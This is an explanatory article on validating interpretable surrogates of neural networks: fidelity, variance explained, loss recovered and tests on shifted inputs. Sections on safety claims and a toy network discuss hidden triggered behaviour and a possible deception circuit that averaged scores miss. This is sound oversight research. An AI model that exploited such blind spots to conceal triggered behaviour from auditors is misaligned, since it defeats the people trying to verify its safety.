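# Validating interpretable surrogates that explain only part of a neural network's output

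## What a surrogate is and what it can be asked to show

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules a trained network follows, and people cannot work them out just by reading the weights. A surrogate is a simpler model that reproduces the network's outputs, or the activity of some of its internal parts, in a form people can read. Most surrogates capture much of what the network does, but not all of it. Validating a surrogate means finding out how closely it matches the network and what conclusions about the network that match supports.

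### Black boxes and why people approximate them

Engineers call a system a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes black boxes that are too complex for anyone to understand from those that their owners keep secret. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are too complex for even the companies that train them to understand. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic write on the front page of their *Transformer Circuits Thread* that nobody really knows how such models work inside.

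A simple approximation of a model can expose faults that are not apparent from its accuracy. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out messages right. Their surrogate, a short list of weighted words, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The classifier was a support vector machine, but the method also applies to neural networks because it needs only a model's inputs and outputs.

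### Surrogates of the output

The oldest surrogates imitate the network's final answer. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, a program that turns a trained network into a decision tree, a flow chart of questions ending in a class. Many earlier extraction methods worked only on networks with a special design or training procedure, but TREPAN needs only the network's answers. It labels the training examples with the network's predictions, then adds questions one at a time, starting in the parts of the tree that many inputs reach and where the tree still disagrees with the network. When there are too few training examples, it generates new inputs and has the network label them, so that each question is based on at least 1,000 cases. In the published experiments, trees were limited to 15 questions and averaged between 9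 and 12 on each task.

Craven and Shavlik judged their trees by fidelity, the share of test examples on which tree and network gave the same answer. Across four tasks it ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. Fidelity is different from accuracy, the share of examples answered correctly. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the tree gave the correct answer on 87.6% of examples but the network's answer on only 85.7%. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found surrogates that matched a network closely but predicted the data worse than a linear model trained on the data directly. A surrogate with high fidelity is therefore evidence about the network, but it may be poor evidence about the world.

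A TREPAN tree is a global surrogate, since it is supposed to hold for every input the network might receive. Linear models (weighted sums of the inputs) and rule lists (ordered if–then statements) can serve the same purpose. A local surrogate covers only the neighbourhood of one input. The best-known method for building one is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in their 2016 paper. LIME takes the input in question and produces many variants of it, by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It records the network's output on each variant, gives more weight to the variants that lie closer to the original, and fits a linear model with a small number of terms. In symbols, it looks for the surrogate g that minimises

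L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where f is the network, L measures the mismatch between f and g, πₓ sets how quickly a variant loses weight as it moves away from the input x, and Ω(g) grows with the complexity of g.

Restricting a surrogate to a smaller region makes it easier to match the network, but can also change the explanation. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, call the size of the region coverage and describe a trade-off between coverage, fidelity and complexity. In one experiment they trained a neural network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, picked one point, and fitted simple linear classifiers inside smaller and smaller circles around it. Fidelity rose as the circles shrank, but the weight on one of the two input features changed from positive to negative. A reader would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions from the wide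 and narrow surrogates about which class the network favours as that feature increases.

The choice of method matters as much as the radius. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) compared six local methods and found that each samples a different neighbourhood around the same input. LIME and KernelSHAP, another popular method, gave conflicting explanations of one prediction from a standard dataset. A fidelity figure for a local surrogate therefore means little unless its author states the region and how the method sampled it.

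### Surrogates of internal parts

Surrogates of a network's output treat the network as a black box. Since about 2023, researchers have also built surrogates for parts of its interior, using activations, the numbers a network computes internally on a given input. Individual activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept across many neurons.

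A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained such models on two small language models. If a is the list of activations at some point in the network, the SAE produces an approximation

â = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …,

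in which each d is a learned direction, called a feature, and nearly all the coefficients c are zero on any one input. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …). The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, the other term penalises using many features at once, and the number α sets the balance between them. One feature in their study responded to apostrophes. When they subtracted it from the activations, the main effect was to make the network less likely to predict the letter "s" next, as one would expect after the apostrophe in "let's".

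An SAE describes a state of the network but not how the network computed it. A transcoder is a sparse, readable model of one step in that computation, and it predicts a component's output from the component's input. The component is usually a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block in every layer of a typical language model that transforms the activations at each word position separately. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders by minimising ‖MLP(a) − TC(a)‖² plus a penalty on active features like the one for SAEs, where TC(a) is the transcoder's output for the MLP input a.

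Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate their reason for preferring transcoders with an example. Suppose a researcher has SAE features on both sides of an MLP block and finds that, on one sentence, a feature for Polish surnames activates a certain later feature. The experiment does not show whether Polish surnames have this effect in other sentences, or whether English surnames would do the same. With transcoders, the influence of one feature on another is the earlier feature's activation on this input multiplied by a connection strength that depends only on the weights and is therefore the same for every input. This makes the analysis more general, but the connection strength belongs to the transcoder, and it describes the network only as far as the transcoder is faithful to it. Some features are also hard to interpret. In a blind comparison, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 randomly chosen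 transcoder features and in 38 of 50 SAE features.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model at once with cross-layer transcoders, whose readable features can also write to later layers. The resulting replacement model runs like the original and contains components that people can inspect.

Explanations in words are surrogates too. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model read passages on which a feature was active and write a short description, such as "legal terms and court case references". The model then predicted, from the description alone, how active the feature would be on other passages. The description and the model reading it together produce predictions that a validator can compare with the real activations.

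### The residual

The residual is the network's value minus the surrogate's value on the same input. When the surrogate imitates a list of activations, the residual is also a list, and when the outputs are classes, it consists of disagreements between the network and the surrogate. The residual is unrelated to a transformer's "residual stream", the running total to which each layer adds its output.

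Residuals are rarely zero. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the network perfectly would equal the network, and nobody would need the original. That can happen when the network computes something simple, but a network is usually hard to read because it does more than a short description can capture. A larger surrogate will often shrink the residual, but in some domains only a very large tree could describe the network closely, and a tree that large is no easier to read than the network. Craven and Shavlik capped the size of their trees for this reason.

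A surrogate can miss part of a model's behaviour because of its vocabulary as well as its size. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain the label. A surrogate that describes images only by their patches will therefore miss this behaviour, however many patches it lists.

Rudin argues that an explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong cannot rely on any of them. She recommends models that are readable from the start, and notes that a three-rule model using age and past crimes predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Her advice is strongest for tabular data of that kind. Nobody has built a readable substitute that matches a large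 language model, so people who must judge such a model have to use surrogates and learn where those surrogates fail.

### Three claims a surrogate may support

People use surrogates to support claims of very different strength. The weakest, a *prediction claim*, is that the surrogate predicts what the network will output for a given input. Anyone who can query the network can test this claim by comparing the network's outputs with the surrogate's.

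A *mechanism claim* is stronger. It is the claim that the surrogate turns inputs into outputs by the same intermediate steps as the network. Matching outputs cannot establish this, since different calculations can give the same answers. Rudin again uses COMPAS as an example. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data, so the linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history.

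The same gap exists inside a network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that an SAE may reconstruct activations by a different procedure from the one that produced them, and Ameisen and colleagues say their own replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original. Evidence that a surrogate shares the network's mechanism has to come from interventions, which are deliberate changes to inputs or activations. If the two share the same steps, changing one step should have the same effect in both.

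*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open language models can stand in for closed ones, adds a test that falls between comparing outputs and comparing mechanisms. The experimenter deletes parts of the input one at a time to check whether both models depend on the same ones. Like the comparison of outputs, this test needs only the probabilities that the models assign to their outputs. Comparing mechanisms requires access to the models' internals, which outsiders seldom have for commercial systems.

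The most ambitious use of a surrogate is to support a *safety claim* that the network does nothing dangerous beyond what the surrogate shows. The main worry is hidden behaviour, which appears only under narrow conditions called the trigger. The surrogate's successes are weak evidence for a safety claim, because the claim is about what the surrogate leaves out. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a network's computations and finds no circuit for deception, though one may lie in the other 70%. They add that even a thorough search of the surrogate would not rule out a dangerous mechanism, since the network can contain mechanisms that the surrogate lacks.

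Validation proceeds from the weakest claim to the strongest. Measuring the fit comes first because it takes little effort and shows how much of the network's output the surrogate leaves unexplained (the residual). Tests on new inputs and comparisons with random baselines and rival explanations then test whether a good score reflects anything about the network. Descriptions in words need separate checks. Interventions test claims about mechanism. A safety claim requires examining the residual, searching it for triggers, and bounding what the search could have missed.

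### A toy network

A very small example makes it possible to follow these tasks with the right answer in view. The network takes three inputs and computes

f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 20t.

The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, meaning random numbers that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, neither of which carries information about the other. The input t equals 1 on one input in 10,000 and is otherwise 0. The surrogate is

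g = 3x₁ + 4x₂.

The variable t represents a trigger, and the term 20t represents the hidden behaviour. In a real network, the trigger does not arrive as a separate, labelled input, and nobody can read the formula directly. In the toy example, g treats x₁ and x₂ exactly as f does, so the prediction claim and the mechanism claim both hold whenever t is 0. If the behaviour represented by 20t is dangerous, the safety claim is false by construction.

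## Measuring how much of the output the surrogate captures

Researchers use several scores to compare a surrogate's outputs with the network's, and each of them leaves out some kind of error.

### Fraction of variance explained

When the output is a number, the usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which statisticians call R²:

FVE = 1 − E[(f − g)²] / Var(f).

As before, f is the network's output and g is the surrogate's, so f − g is the residual. E stands for the average over the test inputs. Squaring the residual stops positive and negative errors from cancelling, and makes one large error count for more than several small ones with the same total. The denominator, Var(f), is the average squared distance between the network's output and its mean, which is also the average squared error of a surrogate that always outputs that mean. FVE therefore measures how much better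 the surrogate does than a constant guess. A perfect surrogate scores 1, the constant guess scores 0, and a surrogate with a larger average squared error scores below 0, with no lower limit.

For a list of activations, the formula replaces the squared difference with the squared length of the residual. Many papers report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which some call normalised mean squared error. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses this version and notes that it can exceed 1, which makes the FVE negative.

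Some researchers instead report the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of E[(f − g)²]. It is in the same units as the output, but a reader needs something to compare it with. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) used RMSE in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* to score LIME's local surrogates of a small neural network that classified wines. The average RMSE rose from 0.064 in the narrowest neighbourhood to 0.811 in the widest. Because the network's outputs were probabilities, a surrogate that always output 0.5 would have had an RMSE of at most 0.5. LIME therefore did worse than a constant in the widest neighbourhood, and its FVE there would have been negative.

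### Why correlation is a weaker test

Correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and ignores differences in scale and offset. Suppose the network's output has mean 0 and variance 25, and the surrogate is g = f/2 + 10. The correlation is exactly 1, because g lies on a rising straight line when plotted against f. But the residual is f/2 − 10, its mean square is 25/4 + 100 = 106.25, and

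FVE = 1 − 106.25/25 = −3.25.

This surrogate ranks all inputs in the same order as the network, which is enough for someone who only wants to know which of two inputs the network scores higher. But it predicts the output itself much less accurately than always answering 0 would.

The formula above uses the mean squared error, which equals the variance of the residual plus the square of the residual's mean (6.25 + 100 in this example). *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), which proposes a method for analysing features in language models, defines FVE using only the variance. This removes the penalty for a constant offset, so the same surrogate would score 1 − 6.25/25 = 0.75.

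### What a missed behaviour costs

In the toy network from the previous section, f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 20t and the surrogate is g = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The surrogate's output has variance 3² + 4² = 25. The residual is 20t, which is 20 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on all the others, so its mean square is 400/10,000 = 0.04. The rare term also adds about 0.04 to the variance of the network's output. The score is therefore

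FVE = 1 − 0.04/25.04 = 0.9984.

The standard deviation of the ordinary output is 5, so the surrogate misses a shift of four standard deviations and still scores 0.9984. Another surrogate that was wrong by 0.2 on every input would get the same score, although its errors might not matter.

The same calculation works for any rare behaviour. Suppose a surrogate is exact except on a fraction p of inputs, where it misses a shift of size s. Its mean squared error is (1 − p) × 0 + p × s² = ps². If σ is the standard deviation of the network's output, then

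1 − FVE ≈ p(s/σ)².

Missing a behaviour lowers the surrogate's score by roughly the behaviour's frequency times the square of its size. This is approximate because the behaviour itself adds a little to the variance.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Size in standard deviations | Loss of FVE (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 0.0016 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
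| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 | 0.000016 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

Missing the toy network's hidden behaviour lowers the fraction of variance explained (FVE) so little that ordinary errors usually hide the drop. A surrogate with an FVE of 0.95 leaves 0.05 of the variance unexplained, which is about thirty times that drop, and FVE doesn't distinguish a rare large error from many small ones.

A high FVE shows that large errors are rare on the kind of input tested, but not that they are absent or harmless. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs on which the residual reaches k standard deviations of the output is at most (1 − FVE)/k². With an FVE of 0.9984 and k = 4, that is at most one input in 10,000. The bound assumes that the FVE measured on the test set is accurate. A small test set would probably contain no triggered input, and the toy surrogate would then get a perfect score of 1.

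### When one direction dominates the variance

Surrogates of activations can also get a high FVE by reproducing the wrong thing well. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models and found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the activations. The cause is a small number of extremely large values, which early layers write and which later layers use to steer attention. If w is the share of the variance along this direction, then

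FVU = w × FVU(dominant direction) + (1 − w) × FVU(everything else).

An SAE reproduces the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The second term is multiplied by 1 − w, which is also small. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The reported error was too small by a factor of about 890.

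This matters much more for some SAEs published by other groups than for others. Delisle and Tan divided the error outside the dominant direction by the reported error. The median ratio was 98.8 for Qwen Scope, 2.1 for Google's Gemma Scope 2, and between 1.02 and 1.05 for three other collections. Qwen Scope's developers had left out extremely large activations during training. When Delisle and Tan also left them out in testing, which removed about 0.8% of activations, the ratio fell to about 1.03. For one set of SAEs trained on GPT-2, the ratio was 10.9 on the raw activations and 1.03 after rescaling each activation to a standard size. An FVE for activations is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which activations it covers and how they were scaled.

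### Matching the network and matching the truth

An FVE depends on what the surrogate is compared with and which group of inputs is used. Eshbaugh studied both by fitting linear surrogates to small neural networks. Eshbaugh calls the FVE of such a surrogate the network's linearity score, since it measures how closely a weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce the network's output. As a check, Eshbaugh first trained a network on an artificial curve, y = x sin(x) plus noise, which no straight line fits. The second dataset contained real medical insurance costs.

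| R² of … | Artificial curve | Insurance costs |
|---|---|---|
| linear surrogate, compared with the network | −0.01 | 0.92 |
| network, compared with the true values | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| linear model fitted directly to the data, compared with the true values | −0.01 | 0.78 |
| linear surrogate, compared with the true values | −0.01 | 0.67 |

In the insurance column, the surrogate's fidelity to the network is 0.92, but its accuracy against actual costs is only 0.67, below the 0.78 of the linear model fitted directly to those costs. Eshbaugh concludes that the surrogate missed what made the network better than a linear model. The study establishes that such gaps between fidelity and accuracy occur but not how common they are, because it used only linear surrogates and networks with one or two hidden layers.

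The third experiment used house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of the income range, then tested the network and its surrogate on that range and on the lowest and highest 10%.

| Income group | FVE of the surrogate, compared with the network | Network's error on true prices (RMSE) | Surrogate's error minus network's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | +0.128 |
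| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | +0.199 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | −0.086 |

In the high-income group, the network's errors were much larger than in the range it had trained on, and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. Fidelity stayed at about 0.65 throughout, so an auditor could not tell from it that the network had become unreliable. The surrogate's better accuracy here means that it fails to reproduce some of the network's mistakes, so someone auditing the network should not count it as a merit.

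Eshbaugh takes the fall in FVE to 0.29 in the low-income group as a sign that the network behaves in a highly nonlinear way there. That may be right, but the FVE could also have fallen because the network's predictions for low-income areas lie close together, even if the surrogate's errors are no larger there than elsewhere. Each group's FVE depends on the error divided by the variance of the network's output within that group, so a mean squared error of 4 gives an FVE of 0.84 when the variance is 25 and only 0.20 when the variance is 5. The surrogate's error on true prices was smaller in the low-income group (0.676) than in the middle one (0.718). The RMSE between surrogate and network in each group would show which explanation is right.

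### Agreement and divergence

For networks that choose among classes or give a probability to every possible answer, the simplest score is how often the surrogate's top answer matches the network's. Craven and Shavlik used this score for their trees, and Ameisen and colleagues use it for replacement models.

Agreement can be high for trivial reasons. If a network labels 99% of messages "harmless", a surrogate that labels every message "harmless" agrees with it 99% of the time. Agreement should therefore be reported alongside how often the network gives its most common answer. Missing a behaviour lowers agreement only in proportion to how often the behaviour occurs, however extreme it is. If a surrogate misses a trigger that changes the network's answer on one input in 10,000, agreement falls by 0.01 percentage points.

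Agreement also ignores how confident the two models are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) compares all the probabilities:

KL = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

where P(y) is the probability that the network gives to answer y, Q(y) is the probability that the surrogate gives to it, and the sum runs over all answers. KL is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and has no upper limit. Suppose the network gives two answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the surrogate gives them 0.90 and 0.10. The top answer is the same, but KL is 0.31. If the network gives 0.51 and 0.49 and the surrogate gives 0.49 and 0.51, the top answers differ, but KL is only 0.0008. Agreement would count the first pair as a success and the second as a failure, although the second surrogate is much closer to the network.

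Researchers normally average KL over many inputs, which hides rare behaviour much as FVE does. Suppose that under the trigger the network gives an answer a probability of 0.99 and the surrogate gives it 0.001. KL on that input is about 6.8, but if the trigger occurs once in 10,000 inputs, it adds only 0.0007 to the average. KL also weights each answer by the network's probability. If the network gives a harmful answer a chance of one in 1,000 and the surrogate gives it one in a million, that answer contributes only 0.007 to KL, although an error by a factor of 1,000 could matter in a system that answers millions of questions.

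### Loss recovered

A surrogate for a network's internal parts needs a test that takes the rest of the network into account. FVE treats all errors of the same size alike, but later layers may depend heavily on some directions in the activations and hardly at all on others. Researchers therefore run the network with the surrogate's output in place of the real activations and measure how much worse it predicts text, usually by the increase in cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

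This test can distinguish between surrogates with similar FVE. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how many features their SAEs could use at once. This barely changed FVE, but SAEs with more active features generally preserved the network's predictions better. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs at different places in the network. Errors in the activations had a similar relative size everywhere, but SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on the outputs of MLP or attention blocks. One likely reason is that the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers pass on, while each block only adds to it. McDougall and colleagues also note that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

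A rise in loss is hard to judge on its own, so many papers convert it to a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − Lₙ).

Lₙ is the loss of the original network, Lₛ is the loss with the surrogate inserted, and L₀ is the loss of a deliberately damaged network that serves as the zero point. The result depends heavily on how the network is damaged. For example, if inserting an SAE raises a network's loss from 2.0 to 2.5, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss when the damaged network has a loss of 12, but only 80% when the damaged network has a loss of 4.5.

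Both kinds of baseline remain in use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets all the activations at the chosen point to zero. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces them with their average, on the grounds that zeros push the network into states it never normally enters and so exaggerate the damage. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024) lists both figures for each SAE, so readers can compare the SAEs with results that use either baseline. Reporting the three losses themselves is most useful, because readers can calculate the other figures from them.

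Loss is also a flawed measure of fidelity because it compares predictions with the text, not with the network's original predictions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE that lowered the loss by 0.20 when inserted, so that loss recovered exceeded 100%. Two other designs raised the loss by about 0.10 in the same test. A surrogate that predicts text better than the network must be making different predictions. KL between the original outputs and the outputs with the surrogate inserted measures that difference as error.

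### How much training the error undoes

A language model's loss falls quickly early in training, but later even a small improvement takes a great deal of computation. A small rise in loss can therefore undo the gains from most of the training computation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) measures how much computation it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the network with the surrogate inserted.

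An SAE with 16 million features, trained on one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the activations. But GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The first figure is high because zeroing the activations leaves a network that can barely predict text, so almost any replacement is a large improvement. In 2025 *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* still quoted the 10% figure as an example of how much inserting an SAE can worsen a model's predictions, and proposed adjusting the network to work better with its SAE. This can reduce the loss, but the surrogate then describes the adjusted network, not the original one.

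Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that researchers rarely report this measure, and that they know of only one earlier result to compare with, the one for GPT-4. They studied a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Their method splits the model's weight matrices into thousands of simple pieces and estimates how important each piece is for each input. On average, about 200 of the roughly 10,000 active pieces matter at any one position in a text.

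| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An increase of 0.01 in the loss corresponds to 18% of the training computation, and an increase of 0.31 to 92%. The complete set of pieces recovers 82% but is far too large for anyone to read. The versions without the unimportant pieces are closer to what a person would inspect to explain a given output, and they recover only 8% to 12%.

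Bushnaq and colleagues consider this a good result next to GPT-4's 10%, because they replaced weights throughout the model, while Gao and colleagues replaced the activations of only one layer. They add that the comparison assumes both original models made similarly efficient use of their training. The models also differ greatly in size, and Gao and colleagues found that larger networks need larger SAEs to reach the same error. The measure is hard for outsiders to use, because they need the network's training history or a series of smaller models for comparison. Like the other averages, it barely reflects behaviour that seldom occurs in ordinary text.

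### Choosing a measure for each claim

For a prediction claim, the measure should match the use. Someone who needs the network's actual output should report FVE and RMSE, both overall and for each important group of inputs. Agreement is enough when only the top answer matters, and KL is better when probabilities matter. The larger the unexplained remainder, the more limited the claim should be. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) limits its claim in this way. Its surrogate, which combines many decision trees based on measurable essay features, reproduced an essay-marking network's scores with an FVE between 0.81 and 0.95. The study presents its explanations as an account of the part of the scoring that the surrogate captured, not as a complete breakdown of each score.

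The best of these measures for a mechanism claim about internal parts is the KL divergence between the network's original outputs and its outputs with the surrogate inserted. It reflects how later layers use the activations, and a surrogate cannot improve its score by predicting the text better than the network does. The compute-equivalent loss helps judge whether the remaining gap is large. Good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient, as Bushnaq and colleagues put it, so a poor score is evidence that the surrogate has missed or misidentified part of the mechanism.

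A safety claim depends on the largest residuals, the inputs that produce them, and the error on inputs chosen because they might contain a trigger, so none of the averages is suitable. In the toy network, the average residual is 0.002 and the largest is 20. Only the largest residual reveals the hidden behaviour, and a validator can find it only by testing an input on which t equals 1.

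## Testing the surrogate on inputs it was not fitted to

Most people validating a surrogate split a dataset at random, fit the surrogate to one part and measure its fidelity on the other. This detects overfitting to accidental details of the fitting examples, but it misses errors caused by patterns found throughout the dataset, because a random split leaves those patterns in both parts.

Such an error can be severe in the toy network. Without the rare term 20t, the network computes f = 3x₁ + 4x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the available data, f equals 7x₁ on every input, and the surrogate g = 7x₁ has an FVE of 1 on the fitting data, the held-out data and any further data from the same source. If x₁ and x₂ later vary independently, the residual is 4(x₂ − x₁), which has a mean square of 32. The variance of the network's output is 25, so the FVE falls to 1 − 32/25 = −0.28.

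### Separate scores for each group of inputs

The easiest improvement is to score each kind of input separately on the same held-out data. If a surrogate agrees with the network on 99% of ordinary inputs but only 61% of a group that makes up 5% of the data, its overall agreement is still 97.1%. Eshbaugh, for example, scored three income groups separately.

Each subgroup needs enough examples to give a reliable score. With 100 examples, an agreement of 61% has a standard error of about five percentage points. A validator who tries many subgroups will find some that score badly by chance, so it helps to choose them in advance. Subgroup scores don't measure agreement on kinds of input that are missing from the data, and testing those requires deliberately changing the inputs.

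### Planned shifts in the inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) made such changes with small transformers trained on tasks whose structure they controlled. The first task was bracket matching. In a balanced sequence such as ( [ ] { } ), every closing bracket matches the most recent bracket that is still open, and the depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. They trained a two-layer network on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. It had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the opening brackets they matched.

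The simplifications applied to attention, the operation by which a transformer reads from earlier positions in a text. At each position the network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, at each earlier position. It reads mostly from the positions whose keys match best. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

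- **Dimensionality reduction** kept only the few directions that account for most of the variation in the keys and queries.
- **Clustering** sorted the keys and queries into groups and replaced each one with the centre of its group.
- **One-hot attention** made the network read only from the single best-matching position.

They fitted the first two simplifications to 1,000 training sequences, while the third needs no data. They then ran the network with each simplification in place and compared its predictions with the original network's.

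| Test sequences | Original network | Reduced keys and queries | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket patterns seen in training, with different bracket types | Perfect accuracy | Nearly 100% agreement with only 4 of 32 dimensions | Faithful |
| New bracket patterns | Nearly perfect accuracy | Considerably lower agreement | Faithful |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% accuracy | Lower agreement, with errors at depths 11 and 12 where the network succeeds | Slightly more accurate than the network |

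Clustering produced the same kind of gap as dimensionality reduction. Someone studying either simplified model would underestimate how well the network handles new patterns. One-hot attention led to the opposite mistake. On deep sequences, the original network sometimes makes wrong predictions because it attends to other brackets as well, even though it gives the right one the most attention. The simplified model avoids these errors by reading only from the position with the most attention, so someone studying it would overestimate the network's ability.

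The second task was predicting the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer networks on Java functions, then simplified the keys and queries of one attention head at a time. (A head is one of several attention units that work in parallel within a layer.) They counted how often the simplified network made the same prediction as the original when the original was right. The two networks agreed more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification.

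The gap was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which the network can often predict from the nearby text. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the function. In the worst case, reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head seemed to help copy earlier text, and it evidently relied more on the discarded dimensions in unfamiliar languages.

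Some shifts produced no gap. Agreement was no worse on Java functions with deeper nesting than those in training, perhaps because brackets in real code come with other clues. Friedman and colleagues found mixed results on a task of translating simple instructions into commands, with no gap for new combinations with the verb "jump" and a small, consistent one for longer sequences. A surrogate that passes a test under one shift may therefore fail under another.

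They attribute the gaps to important features that a network may represent only weakly. In the bracket network, one of the strongest directions encoded whether the depth was odd or even. The simplified models kept this coarse information but lost some of the finer detail, and they often attended to a position off by an even number of places. The coarse information was enough for familiar sequences. Fitting the simplification to shifted data as well might shrink the gap, but a method that keeps the directions with the most variance can still discard a weak feature that matters. The experiments covered small networks and simplified one component at a time, so they do not show how large the gaps would be in a large language model.

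### What a shift can show about the mechanism

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that shifted inputs should be a standard test of any proposed mechanism, because an explanation checked only on the data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. They recommend shifts that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. Making x₁ and x₂ independent in the toy example is such a shift, because it leaves the network's formula unchanged but removes the dependence between the inputs that made 7x₁ look right.

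*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) tested surrogates for a network that had learned to play a grid game with a key, a door and a goal. The surrogates fitted on an 8×8 grid included a list of nine rules about how objects relate to one another and decision trees that used the coordinates of each cell. Both matched the network on that grid. On 6×6 and 16×16 grids, the trees scored zero, while the rules scored 0.947 and 0.988, close to the network's own results. The trees failed because they relied on coordinates, which mean something different on a grid of another size.

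The test must compare the surrogate's output with the network's output, not with the correct answers. If the surrogate fails, its mechanism may have been wrong from the start, or the network may use a different mechanism on the new inputs. In the second case, the surrogate could still be right about the original inputs. Only an intervention on the network can distinguish the two cases.

### How far a local surrogate extends

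A local surrogate makes no claim outside its neighbourhood, so its author has to decide how large that neighbourhood should be. A simple curve shows what the choice involves. Suppose the network computes f = x², and a linear surrogate covers the inputs within a distance r of x = 1, all equally likely. The best straight line then has

FVE = 15/(15 + r²).

The FVE is 0.98 for r = 0.5, 0.94 for r = 1 and 0.63 for r = 3. A surrogate used outside its region can be wrong without any sign of error. For example, the surrogate fitted with r = 1 predicts 7.3 at x = 4, where the network's output is 16.

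Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that coverage should be a separate criterion for judging surrogates, because an accurate and simple surrogate of a tiny region is of little use. Between two surrogates with equal fidelity and complexity, they prefer the one with wider coverage. They recommend fitting surrogates at many radii instead of looking for a single correct radius. On diabetes data, shrinking the radius generally raised fidelity and allowed surrogates with fewer terms.

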